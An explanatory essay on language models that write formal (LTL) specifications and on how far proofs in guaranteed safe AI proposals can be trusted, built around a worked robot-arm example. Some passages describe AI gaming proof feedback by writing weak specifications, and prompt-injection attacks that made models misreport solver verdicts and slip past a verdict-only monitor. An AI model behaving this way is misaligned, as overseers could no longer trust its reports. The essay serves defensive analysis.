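# Language models that write formal specifications, and what a safety proof built on them is worth

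## From an English requirement to a verified system

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system has a stated property in every situation that a model of the system allows. Testing cannot do this because it examines only the runs that somebody thought to try. Engineers have used formal verification on systems including Windows device drivers, NASA's Deep Space-1 spacecraft and a Dutch storm surge barrier (Katoen, 2018, *Introduction to Model Checking*). The property must be written in a formal language, which has an exact grammar and meaning, because neither a proof nor a search algorithm can work on an English sentence. So somebody has to turn what the engineers want into a formula. According to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), industry still relies mostly on experts who do this by hand, slowly and with mistakes. Language models can now produce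 such formulas in seconds, and researchers have begun to connect the models to tools that verify systems and plan their actions.

In the resulting pipeline an English requirement goes in at one end and a verdict, "the system satisfies the formula", comes out at the other. The proof behind the verdict can be flawless while the formula is the wrong one. To see where that can happen it helps to follow a single requirement the whole way:

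> When the door opens, the arm must stop and stay stopped until the operator resets it.

The arm is a robot arm in a fenced cell, which people enter through the door. The example is made up, not taken from a real machine or a model's output, and is small enough to check by hand.

### From intent to formula

The pipeline starts from an intent, meaning what the people who wrote the requirement want the system to do. The sentence they write captures only part of that intent. The requirement above doesn't specify what should happen if the operator has gone home, or whether a reset pressed at the moment the door opens counts. Such gaps are common. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* points to phrases such as "will be set" and "unless", which leave the timing implicit.

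The next component is the translator, which is the language model with its prompt and settings. It takes the English sentence, some instructions and usually a few worked examples, and produces a formula and a list of what each symbol in the formula refers to in the world. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested a nearly minimal version of this step. They gave six models 15 requirements from industrial and university software documents, with a prompt that contained two examples and asked for a formula and a short explanation. They ran five independent attempts per requirement and model, and judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. On a single attempt, the best model (GPT 5.2) was right 83% of the time and the weakest (GPT 5-mini) 63%.

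Newer models have replaced these, and 15 requirements is a small sample, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than the percentages. Newcomb and Ochoa's counts add up to 137 errors, and some formulas had more than one. Only 2 were syntax errors, which a parser catches. In 23 cases the formula could be true while the system violated the requirement, and in 18 an expected temporal operator was missing.

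Some translators build a formula piece by piece. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for robots in which a language model chooses one operator or symbol at a time. In the paper's example, the robot is told to pick up the red box and place it in storage. The system derives three symbols from this instruction (the robot has picked up the box, the robot is in the storage area, the robot has put down its load) and joins them into a formula. A planner then computes the robot's actions from the formula, so if the formula is wrong, the plan can fail to carry out the instruction.

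The symbols are atomic propositions, basic true-or-false statements about one state. The arm example needs three:

- *open*: the door has just opened (true only at the step at which it goes from closed to open)
- *stop*: the arm is stationary
- *reset*: the operator is pressing reset

The definition of *open* is itself a translation decision. Had the translator defined it as "the door is open", every step when the door is open would trigger the requirement again, and pressing reset during that time would free the arm for only one step. That may well be a better safety rule, but it is a different rule, even though the formula would look the same. Newcomb and Ochoa logged 29 badly formulated propositions, and they warn about wording that makes it unclear whether a proposition describes a state or an event.

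### Reading the formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about sequences of states. Time moves in steps, and a trace is an endless sequence of states, each of which fixes which propositions are true. The ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then) work within a state. Four operators reach across time:

- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
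- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q need never come, in which case p stays true forever.

*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of formula templates, defines the weak until operator, p W q, as (G p) ∨ (p U q). Neither U nor W requires p to hold at the step when q first becomes true. If q is already true, both are satisfied immediately.

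If-then causes the most trouble of the four. It is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false, so the whole statement is true whenever the left side is false. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. A typical wrong answer was a formula meaning that whenever a certain mode is active and neither condition holds, the override is permitted at the next step. When either condition holds, the left side is false, so the formula is true even if the machine permits the forbidden override. About one in six attempts at this requirement was correct.

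A formula is true of a trace if it is true at the trace's first step, and this is why so many requirements need a G on the outside. For the arm, the correct formula, by stipulation, is

A = G(open → (stop W reset))

At every step, if the door has just opened, the arm is stationary from that step until the operator resets it, or forever if the operator never does.

### From formula to verdict

The verifier takes the formula and a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For the cell, engineers would describe the controller, the brake, the door and the operator. The result is usually a transition system, which consists of a set of states labelled with atomic propositions and a relation that defines which state may follow which. It determines every trace that the modelled cell can produce. Unlike the formula, it also specifies how much real time a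 step takes and what the operator might do (for example, press reset at any moment, or never press it).

A model checker searches the world model for a trace that violates the formula. It usually builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is false, then looks for a trace that the automaton and the model share. Any such trace is a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in or loops through the violation. If there is none, the property holds for the whole model. NuSMV and Spin are widely used model checkers. A theorem prover instead produces a proof, which a small proof checker confirms step by step, so nobody needs to trust whatever found the proof.

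In the procedure that Katoen teaches, when a property is violated, engineers analyze the counterexample and then change the model, the design or the property. When a property is satisfied, they move on to the next one. Engineers therefore tend to notice a formula that is too strict, because it fails, but the procedure gives them no reason to recheck one that is too weak and passes.

### Verification and validation

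This can go wrong in two ways, and engineers have a standard term for checking for each. Verification, in Katoen's phrasing, checks "that we are building the thing right", and validation "that we are building the right thing". In the pipeline, verification checks whether the system satisfies the formula, and validation checks whether the formula matches the intent.

Sources differ on what validation checks. Course slides at UC Irvine use a definition from a 1984 article by B. W. Boehm, in which validation compares finished software with its requirements. NASA's *SWE-055*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, applies the word to the requirements themselves, which must match what the customer needs. NASA's sense is the relevant one here, and the agency illustrates it with the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. The interface documents called for metric units in a ground software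 file, but the software's requirements led to English units. Checking the code against those requirements would have found nothing wrong, and NASA concludes that validating the requirements could have prevented the loss.

A translation error, then, is a disagreement between formula and intent on at least one possible behaviour of the system. Nobody can compute that directly, since intent is not a mathematical object, so researchers use stand-ins. Sundarsingh and colleagues define a formula as correct if the robot plans that satisfy it are exactly those that satisfy the English instruction. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, count an error whenever the output is not equivalent to a reference formula. A program can test whether two formulas are equivalent, meaning true of exactly the same behaviours. But a reference formula is itself someone's translation, and Wang and colleagues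 found 114 instructions in their benchmark that had conflicting reference formulas.

The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nothing else in the pipeline checks. A proof checker takes the prover out of the trusted base by checking its proofs, but the translator remains there because nothing described so far checks its output.

### Five candidate formulas

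Here are five formulas that a translator might plausibly return for the arm:

- A = G(open → (stop W reset))
- B = G(open → (stop U reset))
- C = G(open → F stop)
- D = open → (stop W reset)
- E = G((open ∧ ¬reset) → (stop W reset))

Four short traces show how they differ. In each, the door opens once, and the operator presses reset only where the table lists it.

| Trace | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
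| Door opens at step 0; arm stops at step 1 and stays stopped | false | false | true | false | false |
| Door opens at step 0 and the operator presses reset at that step; arm never stops | true | true | false | true | true |
| Door opens at step 0; arm stops at once and stays stopped | true | false | true | true | true |
| Door opens at step 1; arm never stops | false | false | false | true | false |

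B is strictly stronger than A. Whenever "stop U reset" is true, "stop W reset" is also true, so A accepts every trace that B accepts. A also accepts the table's third trace, in which the arm behaves correctly but the operator never comes, and B rejects it. B is an easy mistake because the English requirement uses the word "until" and U is the LTL operator with that name. Newcomb and Ochoa, Sundarsingh and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all introduce LTL with always, eventually and until, but leave out W. Without W, A becomes G(open → ((G stop) ∨ (stop U reset))), which a translator will write only if it has considered the case where the operator never comes.

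With B as the specification, the model checker would reject a good controller and show a run in which the arm stops and waits forever. An automatic test of whether any controller could satisfy the formula would give the same warning earlier. The engineers might then notice the U. They might instead add to the world model an assumption that the operator always presses reset eventually, and then A and B agree on every trace that the model allows. Proofs that something eventually happens often need an assumption like this. The textbook chapter *An introduction to model checking* proves that a lift eventually serves every request, but only with an option switched on that rules out runs in which the process stays idle forever. A bad repair would be to have the controller send the reset signal itself after a timeout. If the model treats that signal as *reset*, B is true and the arm starts moving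 with someone in the cell.

D is strictly weaker than A because it applies A's condition only at the first step. Every trace that satisfies A also satisfies D, but D puts no constraint on a door that opens later. If the cell always starts with its door closed, D is true of every run whatever the arm does, and the model checker will quickly report that it holds. Automatic checks can look for this failure, which reviewers can miss. Newcomb and Ochoa print a formula from GPT 5.2, (f | !a) -> Xe, where X means "at the next step". It has no outer G, so strictly read it constrains only the first two steps of a run. They accepted every translation of that requirement, which is right if the requirement concerns start-up and too generous if it does not.

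E looks different from A but is equivalent to it, so a grader who compared strings would mark one of them wrong. The formulas treat only one case differently, a step where *open* and *reset* are both true. E requires nothing there, and A requires "stop W reset", which already holds because *reset* is true. E is also the standard textbook form. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92% fitted a small set of patterns, each with a scope that fixes when it applies. E is the pattern "universality" (something is true throughout) with the scope "after Q until R". Dwyer and colleagues define this scope as continuing even if R never occurs, which is the reason for W.

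C and A are incomparable, meaning that each accepts a trace that the other rejects. C accepts a trace in which the arm stops one step late, and A accepts one in which the door opens at the moment of reset and the arm never stops. C also omits the requirement to "stay stopped", so an arm that halts for one step and then moves again satisfies it. An arm that takes a million steps to halt satisfies C too, because F sets no deadline.

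C is easy to mistake for a correct translation. It follows another of the catalogue's templates, "response", and George Mason University's *SPECS Patterns* describes properties of this kind as quite common in specifications of concurrent systems. The lift property correctly uses the same template. Translated back into English, C becomes "whenever the door opens, the arm eventually stops", which is close enough to the original that a busy reader might approve it. Comparing C with a second translation would expose the error, unless the second translation contained the same mistake.

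Suppose that the translator returns C and nobody notices. The world model is accurate and includes the thirty steps the brake takes to stop the arm. The prover finds a proof, and the proof checker confirms every line. The theorem is true, so on every trace of the model, whenever the door opens, the arm is eventually stationary. But even though the proof is correct, someone who reaches into the cell during the thirty steps before the arm stops can still be hit.

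## What guaranteed safe AI proposals say about specifications written by AI

Some researchers want to use proofs like the one about the arm to support much larger claims. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The paper starts with the limits of testing. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A proof would cover every case, but it would show only that the system meets a specification, and nobody has written one for many of the applications in the paper. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write these specifications.

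The guaranteed safe AI framework has the same three components as the arm's pipeline: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier can produce either a full proof or a bound on the probability that the system violates the specification. The AI system can remain a black box. A specification can contain probabilities, and a verifier can work with a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single fixed formula.

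The definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. No verifier can check whether a specification meets this requirement. A proof about formula C, which lets the arm take any amount of time to stop, is as valid as a proof about formula A.

### The ladder of specification levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of making a specification from Level 0 to Level 7. The right-hand column below gives a made-up example of each level for the robot arm.

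| Level | Specification | For the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody states what "safe" means |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | People watch the arm and say whether it looks safe |
| 2 | English, which a black-box AI interprets | A model reads the English requirement and judges each plan |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | An engineer writes formula A |
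| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components for some human concepts | Formula A, with a camera network deciding when a person has entered |
| 5 | Parts that an AI writes and humans audit | A model writes A and its companions, and people check all of them |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Engineers formalise "the cell never injures anyone" |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | (no small example exists) |

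The ranking reflects how much safety an approach would provide "if successfully implemented". It leaves out how likely each approach is to produce a correct specification. Level 5 ranks above Level 3, although an engineer who writes one small formula by hand may well be more likely to get it right than a model that writes fifty.

At Level 2, the AI makes each judgement directly from the English, without a formula, and it may interpret the same sentence differently each time. A verifier could at most prove something about the AI's verdicts, for example that the arm never executes a plan the AI has labelled unsafe.

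Level 4 fixes the logical structure and leaves the meaning of some propositions to a neural network. Suppose a neural network replaces the door switch and uses camera images to report when a person is in the cell. The operators G and W keep their exact meanings and the proof still holds, but only relative to what the network classifies as a person. If the network misses someone who is crouching, the arm can hit them while the formula remains true.

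A model that translates English into formal specifications belongs at Level 5, provided that people check its output. An AI-written formula that nobody audits fits none of the eight level descriptions exactly. It isn't Level 2, because it is formal, but a black-box AI has still interpreted the English, though only once, before the proof, instead of continually. The formula then stays fixed and anyone can inspect it, but that helps little if nobody does. Dalrymple and colleagues treat world models in a similar way. On a separate scale, a world model written by a language model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how much people audit it.

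The meaning of "audited" also matters. Formula D contains the right propositions and the right operator, W, but constrains only the first step because it lacks a G around the whole formula. Reviewers who approved its parts one at a time could miss the omission.

The paper's sample applications differ greatly in how much translation their specifications need. For converting a program from C to Rust, the specification is mostly that the new program is equivalent to the old one, so the old program takes the place of an English requirement. Replacing buggy legacy software is harder because the AI has to infer the intended function from code that sometimes departs from it, and the code alone isn't enough to tell which oddities are bugs and which are features that somebody relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the AI work out the specification with stakeholders. For a medical diagnosis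 system, the paper's specification is still an English sentence: the system should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment.

### The jobs for AI

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI progress to make good specifications easier to create. They say AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise proposed ones, and generate cases in which two candidates differ. These tasks require very different amounts of trust in the AI.

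An AI that suggests a formula is acting as a translator, so it has all the problems described in the previous section. An AI that criticises a formula might point out that B fails if the operator never returns. That would be useful, but the critic relies on its own reading of the English, so it may find nothing wrong only because it misread the sentence in the same way as the translator.

Finding a case where two formulas differ is safer to delegate to an AI. Given A and B, the AI could return the run in which the door opens, the arm stops, and nobody ever presses reset. A simple program can confirm that A accepts this run and B rejects it, so it doesn't matter how the AI found it. A person then only has to decide whether the run is acceptable. However, this method needs a second candidate formula that doesn't share the first one's flaw. If both formulas allow the arm to stop thirty steps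 late, no run that separates them will reveal the delay.

The same part of the paper gives a reason to worry about small errors. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what people want in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans well. An ordinary controller that satisfies formula C might happen to stop the arm promptly anyway, but a planner that searches for the fastest way to finish the day's work will find that C lets it complete the current job first.

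### Proved and useful

The most detailed plan for training a translator appears in the paper's discussion of verifiers. It draws on earlier work by Christian Szegedy, one of the co-authors, and runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system indexes the existing literature in mathematics and computer science.
2. Language models extract definitions and statements from it and translate them into a formal language. The data for this first phase come from a small stock of human-verified translations and from cycle-consistency training, in which a model translates a statement there and back and learns from the mismatch.
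3. A second model, the prover, tries to prove the translated statements, sometimes with the English proof sketch as a guide.
4. If a proof succeeds, and the statement helps to prove other statements as its informal counterpart does, the system counts the translation as correct and trains the translator on it. The prover learns from the successful proof.

This filter makes sense for mathematics because published theorems are mostly true, so a faithful translation should usually be provable. If the translated statement is false, the translation is almost certainly wrong. Requiring the statement to be useful excludes trivial truths such as 0 = 0, which a translator could otherwise return for every input.

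Even in mathematics, though, the criterion cannot establish that a translation is exact. For example, a translator might start with the theorem that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, and write "differentiable" instead of "continuous". The result is true, easier to prove and still useful, but it covers fewer functions. The error would be exposed if a later proof needed the theorem for a continuous function with a corner, but not if every later proof used only polynomials. So the strength of the test depends on how many later results use the statement and how varied they are.

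Safety requirements lack most of what makes the test work. A proof may fail because the system violates the requirement, even if the translation is correct. A successful proof is also weak evidence for the translation, since formula D holds in any model where the door starts closed, whatever the arm does. Checking whether a formula is useful helps little, because C also has consequences that an engineer could use in later proofs, such as that the arm cannot keep moving forever once the door has opened. And a requirement for one robot cell doesn't have decades of dependent results that could no longer be proved if the translation were too weak.

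Dalrymple and colleagues offer the criterion as a training signal and don't claim that it certifies a safety specification. But they describe the translator as a model that turns informal specifications into formal ones, so habits from training could carry over to safety specifications. A translator rewarded when a proof succeeds has some incentive to choose the reading that is easiest to prove, which for a safety requirement is often the weakest. The paper doesn't address whether real translators pick up this habit.

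### Choosing properties that need little translation

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, published a related proposal in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, the proposal builds "provably compliant systems" in layers, starting with sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof that it meets its specification. AI can generate the algorithms. Humans don't have to understand the finished system or its proof, only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. They still have to decide what the system should comply with.

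The example that drew the most criticism was a DNA synthesis machine that refuses to make dangerous sequences. In a conference talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) assumed this would require a formal proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied, in a comment on a post defending the approach (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*), that he and Tegmark had assumed a whitelist of safe sequences, set for example by a biosafety board. The only guarantee needed would be that the machine makes nothing outside that list.

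An approved list reduces the translation problem, because "the sequence is on the list" needs almost no interpretation. People decide the hard question of which sequences are safe, and they can argue about it in English. However, the machine refuses every harmless sequence that the board hasn't reviewed. Dalrymple and colleagues list other properties that are comparatively easy to state, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI hardware that works only within a set area. The method is less useful when nobody can list the permitted behaviours in advance, as with a robot that works around people.

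### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a research programme that grew out of the same ideas. Version 2.0 of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which programme director Nora Ammann published in May 2026, summarises the original from early 2024. The first plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which lets an output through once it has been verified.

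ARIA changed the plan in November 2025, and Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme had intended to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for its workflow, but frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the necessary capabilities would arrive without such a team. ARIA stopped the team selection shortly before applications closed. According to Ammann, £18 million moved from machine learning to the programme's mathematical tools. Those tools were originally for controlling physical systems such as power grids, but now also cover software, hardware and multi-agent AI systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

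Because of the pivot, general-purpose models whose training ARIA doesn't control will presumably draft much of the specifications. Dalrymple argued that a trusted kernel (a small proof checker) gives these models feedback that is harder to game than ordinary software tests, since the code has to be correct in all cases and not only in the test cases. That holds for the proof, but a model that also writes the specification can game the feedback more easily by writing one that the code already satisfies, and the kernel would accept the result.

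In the 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that these are what humans most need to understand. She also describes a database that stores a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, so that everything in it is true given the checker and the axioms. Such a database could still contain thousands of theorems about a mistaken specification.

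A strand of the programme on human-AI interaction is supposed to deal with the problem. Three of its goals concern specifications directly:

- Authoring: people and AI write specifications together and move freely between informal intent and formal text, and between text and diagrams.
- Elicitation: software helps stakeholders to work out and express what they want, including when the knowledge is tacit or spread across several parties. For the arm, it might ask what should happen if the operator has gone home, before anybody writes a formula.
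- Auditing: software shows people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that they have good reason to trust a specification. For formula C, it might show the run in which the arm takes thirty steps to stop.

Ammann would like researchers to develop these, but the thesis reports no results for them and sets no target for how often an audited specification may still be wrong. Ammann hopes that a small human team can steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents, so the people who must read specifications carefully would have far more of them to read. How well people can do this with LTL formulas is an empirical question. Ammann lists how much AI can help as an open question, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

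Some of this work concerns whose intent a specification should express. A formula that sets acceptable risk on a power grid affects people who will never see it, and Ammann wants methods for groups with different preferences to deliberate and bargain over such choices. This complicates the idea of a translation error, which assumes there is an intent for the formula to match.

### Objections to the specifications

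Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing Python programs, distinguishes four layers: the properties that should always hold, the specification, the implementation, and reality. He considers the gaps between successive layers a serious difficulty for every kind of formal method. He says of the guaranteed safe AI framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

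He is right that the problem moves from the neural network to the specification. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the specification is easier to inspect. The framework has a good case when the specification is a formula with four operators, which is easier to examine than a network with billions of parameters. The case is weaker if the specification runs to thousands of AI-written formulas.

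*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses this worry as the "intent-specification gap" and offers several answers. One is that a specification can mark the states a particular system must not enter, without capturing human preferences as a whole. This makes the task smaller, but the arm requirement is already that limited, and the previous section includes three wrong translations of it.

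Another answer is for engineers to verify only that the advanced AI keeps the system in a state from which a simpler, more conservative backup controller can still bring it to safety. This makes the proof much easier because they have to look just a few steps ahead. But somebody has to define "safety" for the backup controller, and if an AI translates that definition from English, it can introduce the same errors.

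The post also proposes narrow AI tools that search for surprising consequences of a specification, much like the jobs that Dalrymple and colleagues list. Finally, it argues that most approaches to AI safety face the same gap, and that a formal specification at least makes it visible. It contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles but it remains unclear how the text will shape the model's behaviour. This last argument is probably the best of the answers, because people from different organisations can read formula C and argue about it, which nobody can do with a disposition encoded in a network's weights. However, they may miss the problem in C because the formula reads quite naturally.

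Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and in the comments he called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He asked for a demonstration project. He also complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the work is feasible, but justify its importance by the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI. A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI largely agreed with the talk but valued the framework for confining errors to two places, the gap between world and model and the gap between world and specification. This claim is more modest than the name "guaranteed safe" suggests, and much easier to defend.

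Andrew Dickson, another critic whom the post quotes at length, mostly doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough, but some of his objections also apply to specifications. He accuses advocates of promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on eliminating failure. The post makes a similar point with the example of a guarantee that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. This corrects Dickson on what is being guaranteed, but the 1% covers only the subsystem's behaviour. If the engineers meant 15°F, which is about −9°C, the bound is still valid but doesn't limit the chance of exceeding the temperature they care about.

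Dickson also argues that AI will help mainly with proofs, while many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. In response, the post predicts AI assistants for formal modelling and compares them to the coding assistants that programmers already use. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because bad code often crashes or gives a visibly wrong answer, whereas a specification that is too weak lets verification succeed. The post opposes fully automating this work because an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could then enter the model. It calls for human experts to write the models with AI assistance and to be able to audit all of them.

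The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Dickson says nobody should expect proofs that chatbots will never misinform users. The post accepts that natural language is too open a domain for such proofs and recommends guaranteed safe AI for supply chains, electrical grids and similar systems. The two sides still disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI these applications would remove.

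### What the proposals leave without a number

Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how to account for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 90%. Neither this calculation nor the paper's discussion of specifications includes a term for the chance that the specification fails to express what people meant.

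The framework has room for such a term because it allows a probability distribution over specifications. An engineer could give formula A a weight of 0.9 and formula C a weight of 0.1, then check how the arm performs under each. But someone has to justify the weights, and the distribution helps only if one of the candidates captures the intended meaning. The weights will still add up to 1 even if every formula omits the case of a person who was already inside when the door closed.

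Another remedy is available for world models but is hard to apply to translation. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a world model can be inexact and still support a sound guarantee, as long as it includes everything that might really happen. The equivalent for a specification would be a formula that accepts only behaviour that people intend, and perhaps rejects some that they would have allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such conservative specifications. Formula B is conservative relative to formula A. But somebody has to compare a formula with the intent to know that it is stricter, and no program can do that. Strictness has its own dangers, as when engineers get B to pass by letting the controller reset itself.

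The safety guarantee therefore depends on the human audit, but neither the 2024 paper's description of its levels nor ARIA's thesis gives an error rate for that audit. If a language model wrote a formula like C and a careful reviewer mistakenly approved it, the formula would still meet the description of Level 5.

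## What has to be trusted when a language model writes the specification

A small program confirmed every line of the proof about formula C, so nobody had to trust whatever found it. Logicians call this the de Bruijn criterion, after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the mathematician behind one of the earliest proof-checking systems. A language model is therefore an acceptable prover even if it is unreliable. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a workflow in which an AI agent proposes lemmas and proof steps and an established verifier accepts or rejects each one, so a bad proposal wastes time but can't produce a false theorem.

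### Why the translator can't have a checker

Treating the translator the same way would be convenient. The model would return a formula with a certificate that the formula is right, and a small program would check the certificate.

The definitions in Huang and Deng (2026), *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, show why a program can't check a translation the way it checks a solver's verdict. A model turns a question into a logical formula φ and passes it to a solver, which returns a verdict v and a certificate c. A checker is sound if it accepts φ, v and c together only when v is the correct verdict for φ. For example, if the verdict is that φ can be true, the certificate is a list of values for the variables, and the checker substitutes them into φ to see whether it is true. All three inputs are formal objects, but a checker for translations would need the intent in place of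 v, and no program can take an intent as input. Huang and Deng have to assume, rather than prove, that φ is faithful to the question.

A program could compare the model's formula with a formal statement of the engineers' intent, but that statement would then be the specification, and somebody would have to check whether it matches what people want. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes a version of this problem for cloud access policies, the files that determine who may read or change which data. If an administrator can describe the policy completely and unambiguously, existing tools can compile it without a language model. If the description is ambiguous, there is no complete reference to check the model's reading against, though people who can't state a complete policy can often still recognise a wrong decision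 about a particular request. Such judgements are useful evidence about a translation, but they don't prove it correct.

Informal input makes it hard to keep the language model outside the trusted base. If the model only rewrote formula A as formula E, a program could prove the two equivalent, and the model would not have to be trusted.

Tools for auditing proofs have the same limit. The proof assistant Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. In the project behind *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), a person and an AI agent translated a mathematics paper into Lean, and the work counted as finished only if that list showed only Lean's three standard axioms. Any other axiom would have meant that the formalization assumed something it should have proved. But the list can't show whether a definition has the intended meaning. An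 appendix to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) therefore sets out the ten definitions on which all of its results rest, and readers have to judge those for themselves.

### The trusted base, item by item

For the robot arm, the trusted base contains at least six things. Each can be wrong while everything else is right.

- The English requirement. If the engineers forgot that a technician sometimes works inside the cell with the door closed, no later step will protect the technician.
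- The mapping from atomic propositions to sensors or code. Suppose the controller sets *stop* when it sends the brake command, not when the arm's speed reaches zero. Formula A is then true of the signals while the arm is still moving.
- The translator, which may return B, C or D.
- The world model. If it assumes that the brake works within one step, a proof of A doesn't cover the thirty steps that the real brake takes.
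- The proof checker, along with the scripts that run it and report its result.
- The restatement of the verdict in English. A model that receives "formula C holds" and writes "the arm stops when the door opens" has dropped the word "eventually".

Huang and Deng call the weakness in the last item the narration gap. They gave five open models small logic problems with independently checked verdicts and asked the models to report the answers. Without interference, four models made no mistakes and Llama-3.1-8B made 4 in 240. The researchers then planted misleading text in the models' input, such as a note claiming that the result came from an outdated encoding, and the models reported the opposite of the truth in 61% of trials. A system prompt that warned them about such text reduced this to 14%, but an attack written to get round the warning succeeded 43% of the time. In more than half of the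 original reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a monitor that checked only the verdict would have missed them.

These were small models and artificial attacks, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. Huang and Deng's remedy doesn't depend on the percentages: a program, rather than the model, computes the answer from the verdict by a fixed rule. For the arm, the program could print "the controller satisfies formula C". That would be reliable but of little use to a manager who can't read C. Printing the original English requirement next to a green tick would be worse, because it would suggest that someone had also verified the translation.

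### What went wrong when experts wrote the specifications

Most of this trusted base already existed when people wrote all the formulas, and there is some evidence about where it fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several servers keep shared data consistent. Each came with a machine-checked proof, but the study found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

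| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could pass an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification left out a property that its users would expect |
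| Distributed protocol | 0 | |

Finding no protocol bugs is impressive, because the researchers looked specifically for them during a search of more than eight months, and such bugs are common even in mature unverified systems. The proofs evidently worked where they applied. Most of the failures came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. For the arm, these would be errors in the world model or in the mapping to sensors. One bug crashed code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified source, because the proof didn't cover the code's memory use.

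The specification bugs in IronFleet and Chapar are the closest precedent for a translation error. IronFleet's servers were built to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't understand the consistency property to include exactly-once execution, so the experts disagreed about what was intended. In Chapar, a sample program was supposed to check that a photo was visible whenever the post announcing it was visible. By mistake it rechecked the post, which it had just found to be visible, so the check could never fail.

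The study's results are only limited reassurance about specifications. Two of the 16 bugs were specification bugs, but the study covered just three systems and excluded bugs in the core verifier, the operating system and the hardware. Experts in verification specified these systems, and a language model that works from one English sentence may know much less about the system.

### Too weak, too strong, or both

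Both of those specifications were too weak. The effect of a translation error depends on how the behaviours that the formula accepts relate to the behaviours that people intend:

- A formula that is too weak accepts everything people intend and something else besides. A bad system can pass, which gives false assurance.
- A formula that is too strong accepts only intended behaviour but leaves some of it out. Any system that passes is acceptable, but good systems can fail.
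- An incomparable formula accepts something unintended and also rejects something intended, so it can pass a bad system and block a good one.

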